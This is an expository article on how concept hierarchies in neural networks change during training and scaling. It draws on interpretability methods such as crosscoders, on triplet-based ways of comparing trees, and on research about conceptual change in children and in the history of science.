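# How a model's concept hierarchy reorganizes during training and scaling

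## What a concept hierarchy is and how two can be compared

A concept hierarchy is a set of concepts ordered by inclusion, with broader concepts above narrower ones. Canary falls under bird, and bird under animal. People often use such hierarchies to make inferences. Someone who hears that robins have a certain kind of bone will expect the same of sparrows and be much less sure about whales. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, also learn to group things this way as they train on examples. Does further training only add detail to these groups, or does it sometimes rearrange them?

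On the refinement view, training adds finer distinctions to a single hierarchy without changing its existing branches. A network first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then birds from fish, and eventually canaries from robins. On the reorganization view, training can also replace one hierarchy with another that groups the same items differently, as biologists did when they reclassified whales from fish to mammals. To choose between these views, we need a way to extract a hierarchy from a network and a way to tell whether a later hierarchy only adds distinctions to an earlier one or regroups its items.

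### How a network learns, and how it grows

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. The weights start out random. A training program gives the network an example, compares its output with the correct one, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody enters any concepts, but groups still form, and *Are theories necessary to constrain concepts?* (Rogers and McClelland, 2000) shows how on a very small scale. Its network received the name of one of 21 plants and animals together with a type of question, and had to switch on the right answers. For a canary and the question of what it can do, these were grow, move, fly and sing. At first the activity inside the network was much the same for every item. As the small weight changes added up, the activity for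 plants became different from the activity for animals.

Language models learn by the same kind of small correction. Most of their learning happens in pretraining, where the task is to predict the next word or piece of a word (a token) in an enormous body of text. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, which let researchers study the model at earlier stages of training. Much of the research on how concepts develop uses Pythia, a suite of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this purpose. Each model comes with 154 checkpoints: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every thousand steps up to step 143,000.

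Scaling means increasing a model's parameters, training data, or computation, and usually all three at once. Pythia partly separates these factors. Its models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. A difference between two sizes at the same training step therefore cannot come from the data.

### Activity, features and the tools that find them

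When a network processes an input, each layer produces a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The vector has 768 numbers in the Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 5,120 in the largest Pythia model. Researchers usually feed the network a fixed set of inputs and stack one layer's vectors into a table with one row per input and one column per artificial neuron (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*). They call this table the network's representation of those inputs at that layer.

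Single neurons rarely correspond to anything a person could name, so many researchers work instead with features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that each respond to one recognizable pattern or concept. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. By their account, a model can have more features than neurons because a space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions.

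Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns a large dictionary of features and approximates the model's activity as a sum of a few of them. Training penalizes both errors in the approximation and the use of many features at once. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The approximation accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the original activity, so the dictionary misses a good part of what goes on in the model.

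Sparse autoencoders fitted to different checkpoints learn separate lists of features, so entry 500 in one list has no relation to entry 500 in another. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads from several layers or models at once and learns one shared list of features for all of them. A feature counts as the same in two places if it is active on the same inputs, even when its direction differs. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted crosscoders to 32 Pythia checkpoints together, while *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) works with two or three at a time. The crosscoder learns a strength for each feature at every checkpoint, and a strength near zero means the feature is absent there.

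### Reading a tree from similarities

To get a hierarchy rather than a list of features, researchers usually measure how similar a model's vectors are for a chosen set of items, then cluster the items into a tree. Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, do this for models that handle both pictures and text. They take ten classes, including bird, cat, deer, ship and truck, and average the vectors of many examples to get one vector per class. A clustering program joins the two most similar classes under a parent, then repeats this with the next most similar pair, which may include a group, until everything hangs from a single root. The researchers name each parent by taking the average of its children and finding the closest entry in WordNet, a large database of English words.

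The tree extracted from a model depends on the set of items, the layer and the type of input, so a comparison of two checkpoints has to hold all three fixed. In one of these models, vectors from pictures alone grouped bird and deer under the label "avifaunal", and adding text descriptions produced a different tree for the same ten classes. Rogers and McClelland found a similar effect in their small network, in the layer that combines the item with the question. When the question was what an item can do, that layer represented all the plants almost identically, because growing was the only thing a plant could do in the training data. The plants' representations were further apart when the question was what an item looks like.

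A clustering program also returns a tree for any input, so the tree may not reflect anything the model has learned. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues tested this in *Latent Taxonomies* (2026). They invented eight entities with nonsense names, arranged them in pairs and pairs of pairs, and gave each group invented properties that its members shared. They then trained existing models further on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating these properties, which made up about 2 to 4 percent of the tokens. No sentence described the tree itself. After this training, clustering recovered the tree exactly from OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, and almost exactly from the 160-million-parameter Pythia. Before it, the same procedure gave trees that did not match. The test was easy because the invented tree was small, balanced and without exceptions, and the published trees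 come from a single run. But the result does show that the structure came from what the models had learned, not from the clustering program or the spelling of the names.

The vectors can form a tree even if the network has no special machinery for hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava, 2026) derives much the same geometry from the tendency of words for closely related kinds to occur together in text.

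### Counting reversed triplets

A simplified network might represent a canary, a sunflower, a robin and a rose along only two dimensions, color and kind (animal or plant). Early in training, yellow and red items are 4 units apart on the color dimension, while animals and plants are only 1 unit apart on the kind dimension. The canary is therefore 1 unit from the sunflower and 4 from the robin, so clustering pairs the canary with the sunflower and the robin with the rose. Later in training, the two distances have swapped, so clustering pairs the canary with the robin and the sunflower with the rose.

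We can compare the two trees by checking, for every set of three items, which two share a branch that excludes the third in each tree. Four items give four such triplets.

| Three items | Pair in the early tree | Pair in the later tree |
|---|---|---|
| canary, sunflower, robin | canary and sunflower | canary and robin |
| canary, sunflower, rose | canary and sunflower | sunflower and rose |
| canary, robin, rose | robin and rose | canary and robin |
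| sunflower, robin, rose | robin and rose | sunflower and rose |

Every triplet is reversed, meaning that a different pair is most alike in the later tree. Another network might instead begin with the four items in one undivided group, all equally far apart, and then split them into birds and flowers. It ends with the same tree, but its early tree had no closest pair in any triplet, so the split resolves four triplets and reverses none.

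Biologists have long compared evolutionary trees in this way, and nothing in the method requires the items to be species. Bansal, Dong and Fernández-Baca (2009), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partially Resolved Trees*, sort the triplets of two trees into those resolved the same way in both, those resolved differently, those resolved in only one of the trees, and those resolved in neither. Their distance between the trees is

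d = D + p(R₁ + R₂)

where D is the number of triplets resolved differently, R₁ and R₂ are the numbers resolved only in the first tree and only in the second, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a missing resolution should count. For the question of refinement the separate counts are more useful than the total. With p set to 1, the network that regrouped its four items and the network that merely split them both score a distance of 4.

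Bansal and colleagues also define refinement: one tree refines another if collapsing some of the first tree's internal branches produces the second. If training only refines the tree, D is zero between any two checkpoints, and R₁ is also zero because no earlier distinction disappears.

Triplets show where a tree has changed, which cruder measures do not. Suppose the early tree groups cod, salmon and whale together and cow and dog together, and the whale then moves to the second group. Of the ten triplets, four are reversed, one becomes resolved, one loses its resolution and four stay the same. All six that changed contain the whale. Counting branch moves would give a score of one, whether the branch that moved held one animal or half the tree.

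When the trees come from a network, near-ties have to be counted as unresolved. Most clustering programs join two things at a time, so they split every group of three or more, and noise would otherwise be counted as reversal. The count of reversed triplets also misses some changes that psychologists would call conceptual. A learner that treats animals, plants and stones as three separate kinds, and then groups animals and plants together as living things, has gained a new concept without reversing any triplet. If it had first grouped plants with stones, the same change would have reversed many triplets.

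### Sudden changes, changes of code and changes of hierarchy

A reorganization can be gradual, and not every sudden change is a reorganization. In the example of the canary and the rose, if the gap between colors shrinks smoothly while the gap between kinds grows, the tree regroups when the two gaps are equal, even though neither gap jumps. Sobotka and colleagues produced a gradual regrouping in real models by training them on one arrangement of the invented entities and then on another that kept the names but sorted them differently. The models gradually became less likely to extend a property along the old groupings, and they learned the new arrangement less firmly than models that had never learned the old one. When a group suddenly splits, by contrast, the hierarchy is refined rather than reorganized. Ge and colleagues found that some features in Pythia appear abruptly and others form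 slowly, but neither pattern by itself shows whether anything changed places.

A network's internal code can also change without changing the tree. Rotating the two-dimensional plane in the example by 90 degrees changes both numbers for every item but preserves the distances between items, and therefore the tree. For this reason, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend first measuring the similarities between items within each network, then comparing the two sets of similarities. The difference between a change in code and a change in the relations between items matters for interpreting a pretraining result from Ge and colleagues. They report that most features in the 160-million-parameter Pythia rotate sharply near step 1,000, so that their directions before and after are almost at right angles, and turn only slowly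 from then on. If the features rotated together, their relations to each other would have survived. The angle between each feature's old and new directions is not enough to tell whether this happened.

A change in code is harder to tell from a change in hierarchy when a network stretches its activity instead of rotating it. Stretching one dimension and shrinking another can rearrange a tree, as it did with the canary, but the next layer can undo the stretch exactly, leaving the network's output unchanged. Some researchers conclude that a good measure should ignore stretching. Kornblith and colleagues disagree. They argue that distances carry real information, because training is sensitive to scale and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar dominant directions. It is safer to look for evidence in behavior as well. Sobotka and colleagues taught their models a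 new property of one invented entity, then measured the probability the models assigned to that property for the entity's nearest relative, compared with similar properties of more distant entities. If a tree has really changed, the pattern of these inferences should change too.

### Change over time and difference between sizes

Two checkpoints of one training run are the same network at different times, so a branch that sits elsewhere in the later tree has moved. Two models of different sizes are separate networks that grew from their own random starts, and a difference between their trees does not mean that anything moved. Because their vectors also have different numbers of entries, researchers have to compare similarities or fit a shared crosscoder, as Lindsey and colleagues did for three models of increasing size.

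Making a model larger does not have the same effect as training it longer. In the experiments of Sobotka and colleagues, models trained on more ordinary text before being trained on the invented entities generalized more strongly along the planted tree. Larger models given the same data generalized more weakly, both across Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and between the 1-billion and 7-billion versions of OLMo 2. The researchers suspect that larger models memorize the separate facts so fast that the groups are less useful to them, and the larger Pythia models did memorize faster. The effect of training time can also depend on model size. Biderman and colleagues found that after about 65,000 steps, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text. This link was missing at earlier checkpoints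 and largely missing in smaller models at any stage.

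## How children's and scientists' concepts reorganize

Psychologists and historians of science were debating conceptual refinement and reorganization decades before language models existed. Their evidence was children's answers and old scientific texts, and they needed a way to distinguish changes in a person's concepts from changes in the person's beliefs. The same problem arises with neural networks, because a model that gives new answers may have learned new concepts or only new facts.

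### New beliefs and new concepts

In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults*, the developmental psychologist Susan Carey (1988) retells a conversation between a mother and her four-year-old son. The boy knew that pigeons, dogs, cows and cats have babies. When his mother asked about worms, he thought for a long time and said that they have "short worms". He explained that babies are small and helpless and need bigger creatures to look after them. He said you could call a short worm a baby, but then you might as well call small rocks baby rocks.

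He may just have had a false belief about worms, or he may have had a different concept of a baby, in which helplessness is essential and being an animal's offspring is not. If children differ from adults only in their beliefs, development is what Carey calls enrichment. The child adds and corrects beliefs, and an adult can state everything the child thinks. In conceptual change, the concepts themselves change, and some of the old beliefs can't be stated exactly in the new terms.

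In conceptual change, one concept can differentiate into two, two can coalesce into one, or a concept can keep its place while its core changes. *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) defines a concept's core as the properties that explain its other properties. To a young boy, babies are babies because they are small and helpless. An older child thinks of a baby as an animal's offspring, which explains why it is small and helpless. Newton changed the concept of weight more drastically, from a property of a single object to a relation between objects.

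Many new distinctions are only enrichment. A two-year-old who can't tell collies from poodles may learn to do so later, while the concept of a dog keeps the same role. Carey argues that a researcher has to study a whole group of related concepts to show conceptual change, because enrichment could also explain a single odd answer about worms.

### Animals, plants and living things

Carey's most detailed case is children's understanding of life and death. She drew on interviews about death, reproduction and the human body, and on experiments that tested which things children think have a given biological property and how broadly they generalize a newly learned one.

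Carey concluded that preschoolers think of an animal mainly as something that acts by itself because of what it wants and believes, much like a person. Because plants do not act, preschoolers group them with rocks and other inactive natural things, and they treat the idea that a plant eats or has babies as a kind of nonsense. By about age 10, children have a simple biology in which the body takes in food and air and delivers them to all its parts, and they have merged animals and plants into a new concept, living thing. Carey notes in her 2000 paper that later research had lowered this age to 7 or 8.

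The child had grouped plants with rocks, so this change reverses triplets rather than just adding a level to the hierarchy. Rogers and McClelland reproduced this general kind of coalescence in a small network.

While children merge animals and plants into one concept, they split another. Adults distinguish things that have died from things that were never alive, but preschoolers, on Carey's account, have a single concept of "not alive" that also includes the unreal and the absent. When she asked them for examples of things that are not alive, they offered George Washington, their grandfathers, monsters and fairies, but never tables or chairs. Her own daughter, at three years and eight months, found it funny that statues are not alive and yet you can see them, because her dead grandfather was not alive either and she could not see him. Consistent with this, Russell and Dennis asked children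 in a 1940 experiment whether a car is "alive or dead", which to an adult is the wrong question, and got the same pattern of answers as researchers who asked whether a car is alive or not alive.

Other psychologists, including Susan Gelman and Frank Keil, think preschoolers already have a biology of sorts. In their view, young children expect each species to have a hidden nature that explains its appearance, and expect body parts to serve purposes. If so, the later change is smaller than Carey supposes, because the child has less to replace. Both sides agree that preschoolers know many facts about animals that they have not yet connected.

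### One concept where physics now has two

Differentiation is easier to examine in the history of physics, where the people concerned left records. Modern physicists treat heat and temperature as different kinds of quantity. Heat adds up, so two identical cups of hot water hold twice as much as one. Temperature does not: if you mix a cup of water at 80°F with a cup at 100°F, you get water at 90°F and not at 180°F. The formula

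Q = mcΔT

relates the two. Q is the heat that goes into a body, m is its mass, c depends on the material, and ΔT is the resulting rise in temperature. A bathtub of lukewarm water can therefore give off more heat than a cup of boiling water, although its temperature is lower.

Joseph Black first drew this distinction between heat and temperature in the eighteenth century. In a 1983 study, Marianne Wiser and Carey examined the earlier work of the Academy of Florence, whose members were the first to study heat systematically with thermometers. The Florentines wrote of a single "degree of heat" that had both a strength, like an amount of heat, and an intensity, like a temperature.

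When a text never separates two ideas, its author may have had a single undifferentiated concept, may have lacked one of the ideas, or may have had both and believed that they always increase and decrease together. To distinguish these cases, Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, examine the role a concept plays in its theory. People with an undifferentiated concept never use the two ideas separately in any systematic way, mix them in some situations without noticing, and have no beliefs about how they relate. If one idea is missing, no trace of it should appear anywhere.

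The Florentines met the conditions for a single concept. They did not measure heat and temperature separately or ask how the two were related, and their "degree of heat" sometimes referred to one and sometimes to the other. Black used the amount of heat to explain the melting of snow and the temperature to say when water freezes, and he had laws connecting the two quantities.

Smith and colleagues also adopt the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's point that an undifferentiated concept need not be vague. The psychologist Jean Piaget had described children's early concepts as diffuse wholes, different in kind from adult ones. On Kuhn's view, a concept such as the Florentine degree of heat is orderly within its own theory and causes confusion only when people apply it to cases where its parts diverge. It also has no place in later physics, which does not treat heat and temperature as two varieties of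 a more general quantity. In the case of the dog breeds, by contrast, the old concept survives as the parent of the new ones.

### Weight and density

Smith and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 78 children aged 3 to 9. They gave each child tasks on size, weight and density, and some of them further tasks on matter and kinds of material. None of the tasks required measurement or knowledge of units.

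Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder reported that some children expect popcorn to get heavier when it pops, because it gets bigger. At times they took such answers to mean that children begin with a single concept combining size and weight. But Smith and colleagues found that even the youngest children distinguished size, weight and material. These children understood weight as how heavy a thing feels and had no concept of density. Between about 5 and 7, children had a single concept that combined "heavy" and "heavy for its size". Only the 8- and 9-year-olds had separate concepts of weight and density, and they had also come to see weight as a basic property of matter.

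The fused concept is therefore a middle stage. Comparing just the youngest and oldest children would have missed it and shown only that the concept of density had appeared. Comparing just a network's first and last checkpoints could miss a middle stage in the same way.

A classroom task shows how to separate weight from density. In *Distinguishing heavier from heavier kind of material*, from TERC, an American organization that develops science and mathematics teaching, children first compare three cylinders of equal size and learn that brass is a heavier material than aluminum, which is heavier than a hard plastic. They then see different amounts of the same materials and judge again which material is heavier. A child who has not separated weight from density will be swayed by how heavy each piece is. According to TERC's *The Child's Ideas for Grade 3, 2. Investigating Weight*, children also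 say that two clay balls of visibly different size weigh the same if both feel light, and that flattening a ball changes its weight.

Children cannot separate density from weight without also changing their idea of matter. According to Carey's *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, younger children think solid objects, liquids and air are quite different sorts of thing, and they count something as physically real if people can perceive it and it acts on other things. Later they group all three together as matter, which always has weight and takes up space. Until then, they may think a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. This change is slow. When TERC asked young third graders about a piece of clay too small to see, only 7 percent said it would both take up space and have weight. Another 40 percent said it would have only one of these properties, and more than half said it would have neither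 or denied that such a piece could exist.

Carey concludes from such cases that when differentiation makes two systems incommensurable, other concepts always coalesce and change their cores at the same time, because each concept depends on the others for its meaning.

Kloos (2010) disputes that such errors reveal a concept, arguing that children and adults confuse density with heaviness because several features of the immediate task compete to determine the answer. If so, the errors should change with the task. Carey reports instead that the same child answers consistently across many tasks, including sorting, ordering and measuring. This consistency is her best evidence for a system of concepts, and the dispute is largely about how far it extends.

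### From a new fact to a new tree

Carey follows a few concepts at a time, whereas the philosopher Paul Thagard asked how much a change disturbs the whole hierarchy and ranked changes from mildest to most radical. *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge* (Bozdag and De Benedetto, 2022) presents his list as follows, with examples involving whales and Darwin. Thagard's own list has nine steps because he divides rules into weak and strong.

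| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Add an instance | That shape in the distance is a whale |
| Add a rule | Whales eat sardines |
| Add a part | Whales have spleens |
| Add a kind relation | A dolphin is a kind of whale |
| Add a concept | The narwhal |
| Collapse a distinction | Darwin gave up the sharp line between species and varieties |
| Move a branch | Darwin placed humans among the animals |
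| Change the organizing principle | Darwin classified by descent instead of by form |

Logicians have theories of belief revision, which describe how a reasoner should accept a new statement and drop old ones that contradict it. Thagard argued that these theories can handle only the first two changes in the table, because the others force adjustments throughout the hierarchy. Bozdag and De Benedetto answer him with a system that revises the hierarchy directly. Write x → y for "x is a kind of y". Their hierarchies have a single top concept and obey two further rules:

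- If x → y and y → z, then x → z.
- If x → y and x → z, where y and z are different, then y → z or z → y.

Under the second rule, a canary can be both a bird and an animal, because a bird is a kind of animal, but a whale cannot be both a fish and a mammal. To reclassify the whale, the system first adds the link from whale to mammal, along with every link that follows from it by the first rule. The result breaks the second rule, so the system keeps only a consistent subset of the links, dropping the one from whale to fish.

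The method reproduces every change in the table except the last, a new organizing principle, which changes what the links mean but may not move them. For example, two biologists might draw the same tree of animals, one to record similarities of form and the other to record common descent.

The concepts of chemistry changed in several ways at once in the eighteenth century. Thagard (2007), in *A estrutura conceitual da revolução química*, a translation of a 1990 paper, compares Georg Stahl's system with Antoine Lavoisier's. Stahl explained burning, rusting and breathing by the release of phlogiston, an inflammable principle. He thought a metal consisted of its ore, or calx, together with phlogiston. Lavoisier held that the metal takes up oxygen, so the calx consists of metal and oxygen. The calx therefore changed from a part of the metal to a whole that contains it. Lavoisier's system also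 placed air, metals and calxes under new kinds and eliminated phlogiston.

Thagard shows that chemistry moved from Stahl's system to that of Lavoisier's 1789 textbook in a series of small steps, although comparing only those two systems would suggest a sudden change. In 1772 Lavoisier suspected that calxes contain air, which would explain why metals gain weight as they turn into calx. By 1774 he had found the same gain in burning phosphorus and sulfur, but he did not know whether all or only part of the air was involved, and he thought Stahl might also be right. By 1777 he had concluded that a separate, purer part of the air was involved, but he did not reject phlogiston outright until around 1783. Other chemists also changed their views one by one. Richard Kirwan published a defense of phlogiston in 1784 and had given it up by 1792, while Joseph Priestley defended it until he died in 1804.

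*Modeling Changing Scientific Concepts with Complex Networks* (Aguilar-Valdez and Degaetano-Ortlieb, 2026) looks for the chemical revolution in the words of some 2,300 texts published by the Royal Society of London from the 1750s to the 1800s. A program found groups of words that tended to occur together in each decade. In the 1780s, "air" headed one of these groups. By the 1800s, "acid" headed it, "oxygen" had appeared at its edge, and "calx" and "phlogiston" had dropped out. This fits the history, since Lavoisier made acids central to his account of oxygen.

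The result depended on how they divided the texts. When each decade's model also included all the earlier texts, the groups kept much the same labels and the shift was hard to see. The collection is entirely in English, so it leaves out what Lavoisier wrote in French. The links in the model have no direction, so they can show that calx and metal belong together, but not that chemists changed their minds about which contains the other. Similarities between a network's vectors have this weakness too, because the distance from calx to metal is the same as the distance from metal to calx.

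### Incommensurability as a mismatch between taxonomies

Kuhn made the word incommensurability famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), and many readers took it to mean that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution live in different worlds. In the 1980s and 1990s he narrowed its meaning considerably. Scientists learn the names of kinds together, as parts of a taxonomy, in which two kinds may overlap only if one contains the other. Two taxonomies are incommensurable where a kind in one overlaps a kind in the other and neither contains the other. Bozdag and De Benedetto build the same restriction on overlap into their hierarchies.

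Kuhn's favorite example was the planets. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets, but not the Earth. After him, the Earth was a planet, the sun was a star, and the moon was a satellite. Both groups of planets include Mars and Jupiter, but each has members that the other lacks. A modern astronomer cannot add the old concept to the new taxonomy as another branch, because it would break the rule against overlap. The conflict is limited to part of the taxonomy, so astronomers on both sides could still agree about which light in the sky was Mars and where it would appear next week.

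The same thing happened in chemistry. In Carey's summary of Kuhn's argument, a modern reader can often work out whether Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" meant oxygen or air enriched with oxygen in a given passage. But a translation that uses a different modern phrase each time no longer shows that Priestley used one term because he thought all these gases shared an essential property. A historian can still learn his system and teach it to others, but that is different from translating it.

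Philosophers have found similar mismatches outside physics and chemistry. In *The Cognitive Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, for example, Andersen, Barker and Chen discuss how ornithologists reclassified birds after Darwin.

Carey believes that young children's concepts are incommensurable with adults' in Kuhn's local sense. One objection is that adults and children understand each other well enough. She replies that the two systems share a great deal and that misunderstandings can go unnoticed. Critics also ask for a childhood equivalent of phlogiston, a central term that refers to nothing in the adult's world. Carey admits that she has not found one but argues that none is needed, since Newton's mechanics is incommensurable with Einstein's without containing such a term.

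The computer science paper *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact way to distinguish a richer conceptual system from an incommensurable one. It proposes that a person's understanding of other minds is a small programming language with special words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Three-year-olds who see that a candy box holds a pencil typically predict, wrongly, that a friend outside the room will also expect to find a pencil in it. The researchers reproduce this error by removing "thinks" from the language, which leaves no way to describe a false belief. The adult's language can still run every program in the child's, along with some that the child's cannot express, so it is richer than the child's but not incommensurable with it.

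Chandra and colleagues contrast this with the change from Python 2 to Python 3, two versions of a widely used programming language. Python 3 has a rebuilt system for handling text and is not compatible with Python 2. They liken this break to the incommensurable changes that Carey describes.

### How a learner can acquire a concept it cannot yet express

Carey's position makes it hard to explain how children learn new concepts. In most theories of learning, the learner proposes hypotheses and keeps those that fit the evidence, but a child who has no concept of density cannot propose a hypothesis about density. Carey's solution is that the learner first picks up a set of symbols and their relations to one another, and gives them their full meaning later. She calls this Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

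Counting is her simplest example. American middle-class children can recite the number words shortly after their second birthday, but they take another one and a half to two years to learn how counting shows how many things there are. At first the list means no more to them than the alphabet. They learn what "one" means, then "two" about seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". For these small numbers, they can rely on the ability, already present in infants, to keep track of three or four separate objects. They then notice that each further word on the list goes with one more object, and they extend the pattern to the remaining words. Learning to count gives children more expressive power, so it is not a case of incommensurability. In 2026, Das and colleagues published a computational model of bootstrapping for number concepts.

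In a course designed by Carol Smith, the placeholder is the formula D = W/V, density equals weight divided by volume. Students can read it as "something equals something divided by something" before they have distinct ideas of weight and density. They work with drawings of boxes that contain dots, where the number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. The course also confronts them with a contradiction in their beliefs, since they say that one grain of rice weighs nothing but accept that fifty grains weigh something. By going back and forth between the drawings and real objects, they learn to use W and D for two different quantities.

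Scientists have to invent their placeholders. Johannes Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever in the sun moves the planets, and spent years working out its meaning through analogies to light and magnetism. Newton's concept of gravity developed from it, although Newton used gravity to explain why planets depart from straight-line motion rather than why they move at all.

One criticism is that Carey treats the symbols as too empty. Landy, Allen and Anderson, in *Conceptual discontinuity involves recycling old processes in new domains*, point to evidence that people judge the order of operations in algebra partly from how the symbols are grouped on the page. The notation is useful from the start because people can process its layout with ordinary vision. Symbols would then not only hold a place but also let people apply old abilities to new subjects.

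### Theories, fragments and ideas that persist

Researchers who accept that students' ideas change radically still disagree about what changes. Michelene Chi argues that a concept is hardest to learn when students have to move it between large category trees, such as matter, processes and mental states. Students commonly treat heat, light and electric current as substances that objects can contain or pass on, but to understand the physics they have to reclassify them as processes. Moving whales from fish to mammals is easier because whales remain animals. Chi's account explains why some errors survive years of teaching. However, Gupta, Hammer and Redish objected in 2010 that physicists also switch between the two ways of thinking and often reason about energy or current as a substance. If experts keep both, learning cannot consist in permanently moving a concept from one category to another.

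Stella Vosniadou holds that children fit what they hear into a framework theory, a few deep assumptions drawn from everyday experience. In 1992 she and William Brewer questioned 60 American schoolchildren about the shape of the Earth. Some described a flat disc, others a hollow ball with people living on level ground inside it, and others two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one underfoot. Vosniadou and Brewer explained these models as attempts to reconcile adults' claim that the Earth is round with the assumptions that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. Most children used one model consistently. But when Nobes and colleagues later had children choose among pictures, they found little sign of such models and many unconnected pieces of knowledge.

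Andrea diSessa thinks that beginners in physics have many small intuitions instead of a theory. In his view, particular situations bring these intuitions to mind, such as the idea that more effort gives a greater result, and students learn by selecting and connecting them. He and two co-workers repeated parts of a study in which Vosniadou had found coherent ideas of force, and they got much less consistent answers.

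If Carey and Vosniadou are right, the learner starts with one tree and ends with another, so some triplets should reverse between the early and late hierarchies. If diSessa is right, the learner has no settled tree early on, so the early triplets should be unresolved or vary from one question to the next. A researcher who used only one set of questions could then mistake a temporary arrangement for a system that the learner later replaced.

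The philosopher Edouard Machery questions Carey's separation of concepts from beliefs. Carey sets aside the main psychological theories of concepts because they rest on how people sort things, and people use everything they believe when they sort. Machery replies that some information comes to mind by default whatever the context, and that this information is the concept. Carey acknowledges that her theory needs a principled way to tell which of a concept's connections fix its meaning. Without one, any new belief about whales could count as a new concept of a whale. In practice, she looks for several connected changes at once, which makes the clear cases clearer but leaves no sharp boundary between a new belief and a new concept.

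Even a completed conceptual change may not remove the earlier concepts. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked 150 college students to judge 200 scientific statements as quickly as they could. Some were true according to both intuition and science, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth." Others were worded similarly, but intuition and science disagree about them, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun." The students were slower and less accurate on the second kind, even in subjects they had learned many years earlier. Part of the earlier view evidently still competes with the later one, but the delay does not show whether a whole theory has survived or only a few of diSessa's intuitions.

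Chandra and colleagues suggest that keeping an old system can make sense. Programmers kept using Python 2 for twelve years after Python 3 came out because their working programs depended on it. In a study by Amsterlaw and Wellman, children likewise showed two or three different understandings of other minds on the same day. A network might also hold two groupings at once, which could explain why the models that Sobotka and colleagues retrained learned their second arrangement less firmly.

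### Five marks of reorganization

We can judge a network by five signs from the cases above. Similarities between its vectors can reveal some of these signs much better than others.

- Differentiation shows up when items that the network represented alike move apart. The items have to separate the two concepts, as a cup of boiling water and a bathtub of lukewarm water do for temperature and heat. Similarities cannot tell an undifferentiated concept from a missing one, or from a belief that two quantities always go together. For that, researchers have to test what the network infers.
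- Coalescence brings separate groups together under a new parent, which similarities can show. Whether the network also uses the new group in its inferences is a further question.
- Branch movement is the easiest to detect, because the reversed triplets all involve the items that moved.
- A new organizing principle may leave most of the tree as it was. Similarities reveal it only for items on which the old and new principles disagree. A lungfish looks more like a salmon than like a cow, but it is more closely related to the cow.
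- Partial loss of translatability leaves at most a trace in similarities, when a group in one tree overlaps a group in the other and neither contains the other, as with the old and new planets. To establish it, researchers would have to show that no combination of the later network's concepts does the work of the earlier one, and the reverse.

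## The view that training only refines one hierarchy

The strongest argument for the refinement view comes from a network so simple that one short formula describes how it learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) derived this formula in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain why, in earlier simulations, broad distinctions formed before fine ones and each formed rather suddenly. In their solution, the training data determine all the distinctions in advance, and training only strengthens them.

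### Animals and plants before birds and fish

Rogers and McClelland describe the pattern in *A PDP Theory of Semantic Cognition* (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is an older name for this kind of modeling). They trained a small network on the properties of a pine, an oak, a rose, a daisy, a robin, a canary, a sunfish and a salmon. At several points in training, they clustered the items by the activity each produced in an inner layer. After 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, all eight items produced nearly the same activity. After 100 epochs, the animals and plants were on separate branches. By epoch 150, birds had also separated from fish, and trees from flowers. The individual items moved apart later.

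At epoch 100 the clustering program joined the oak to the rose, and at epoch 150 it joined the oak to the pine. The plants were still almost tied at epoch 100, so the early triplet counts as unresolved and the change does not count as a reversal.

The order arises because small weight changes for shared properties accumulate, while those for distinguishing properties mostly cancel. Early on, all the animals produce almost the same inner activity, so when the network learns that a canary can move, its answer for the salmon, which also moves, improves too. When it learns that a canary can fly, its answer for the salmon gets worse, and the next salmon example undoes the change. Once the animals have begun to separate from the plants, the properties that distinguish the two groups also produce stronger error signals at the inner layer, which speeds up the split.

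How often a property occurs matters much less. Three of the eight items were yellow and only two had wings, yet the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow. Wings occur together with feathers, flight and the name "bird", while yellow predicts little else. Rogers and McClelland call this pattern coherent covariation. They deny that the network has any general bias toward broad categories. Toys and tools are both broad categories, but the members of each have few properties in common, so a network would be unlikely to separate them early.

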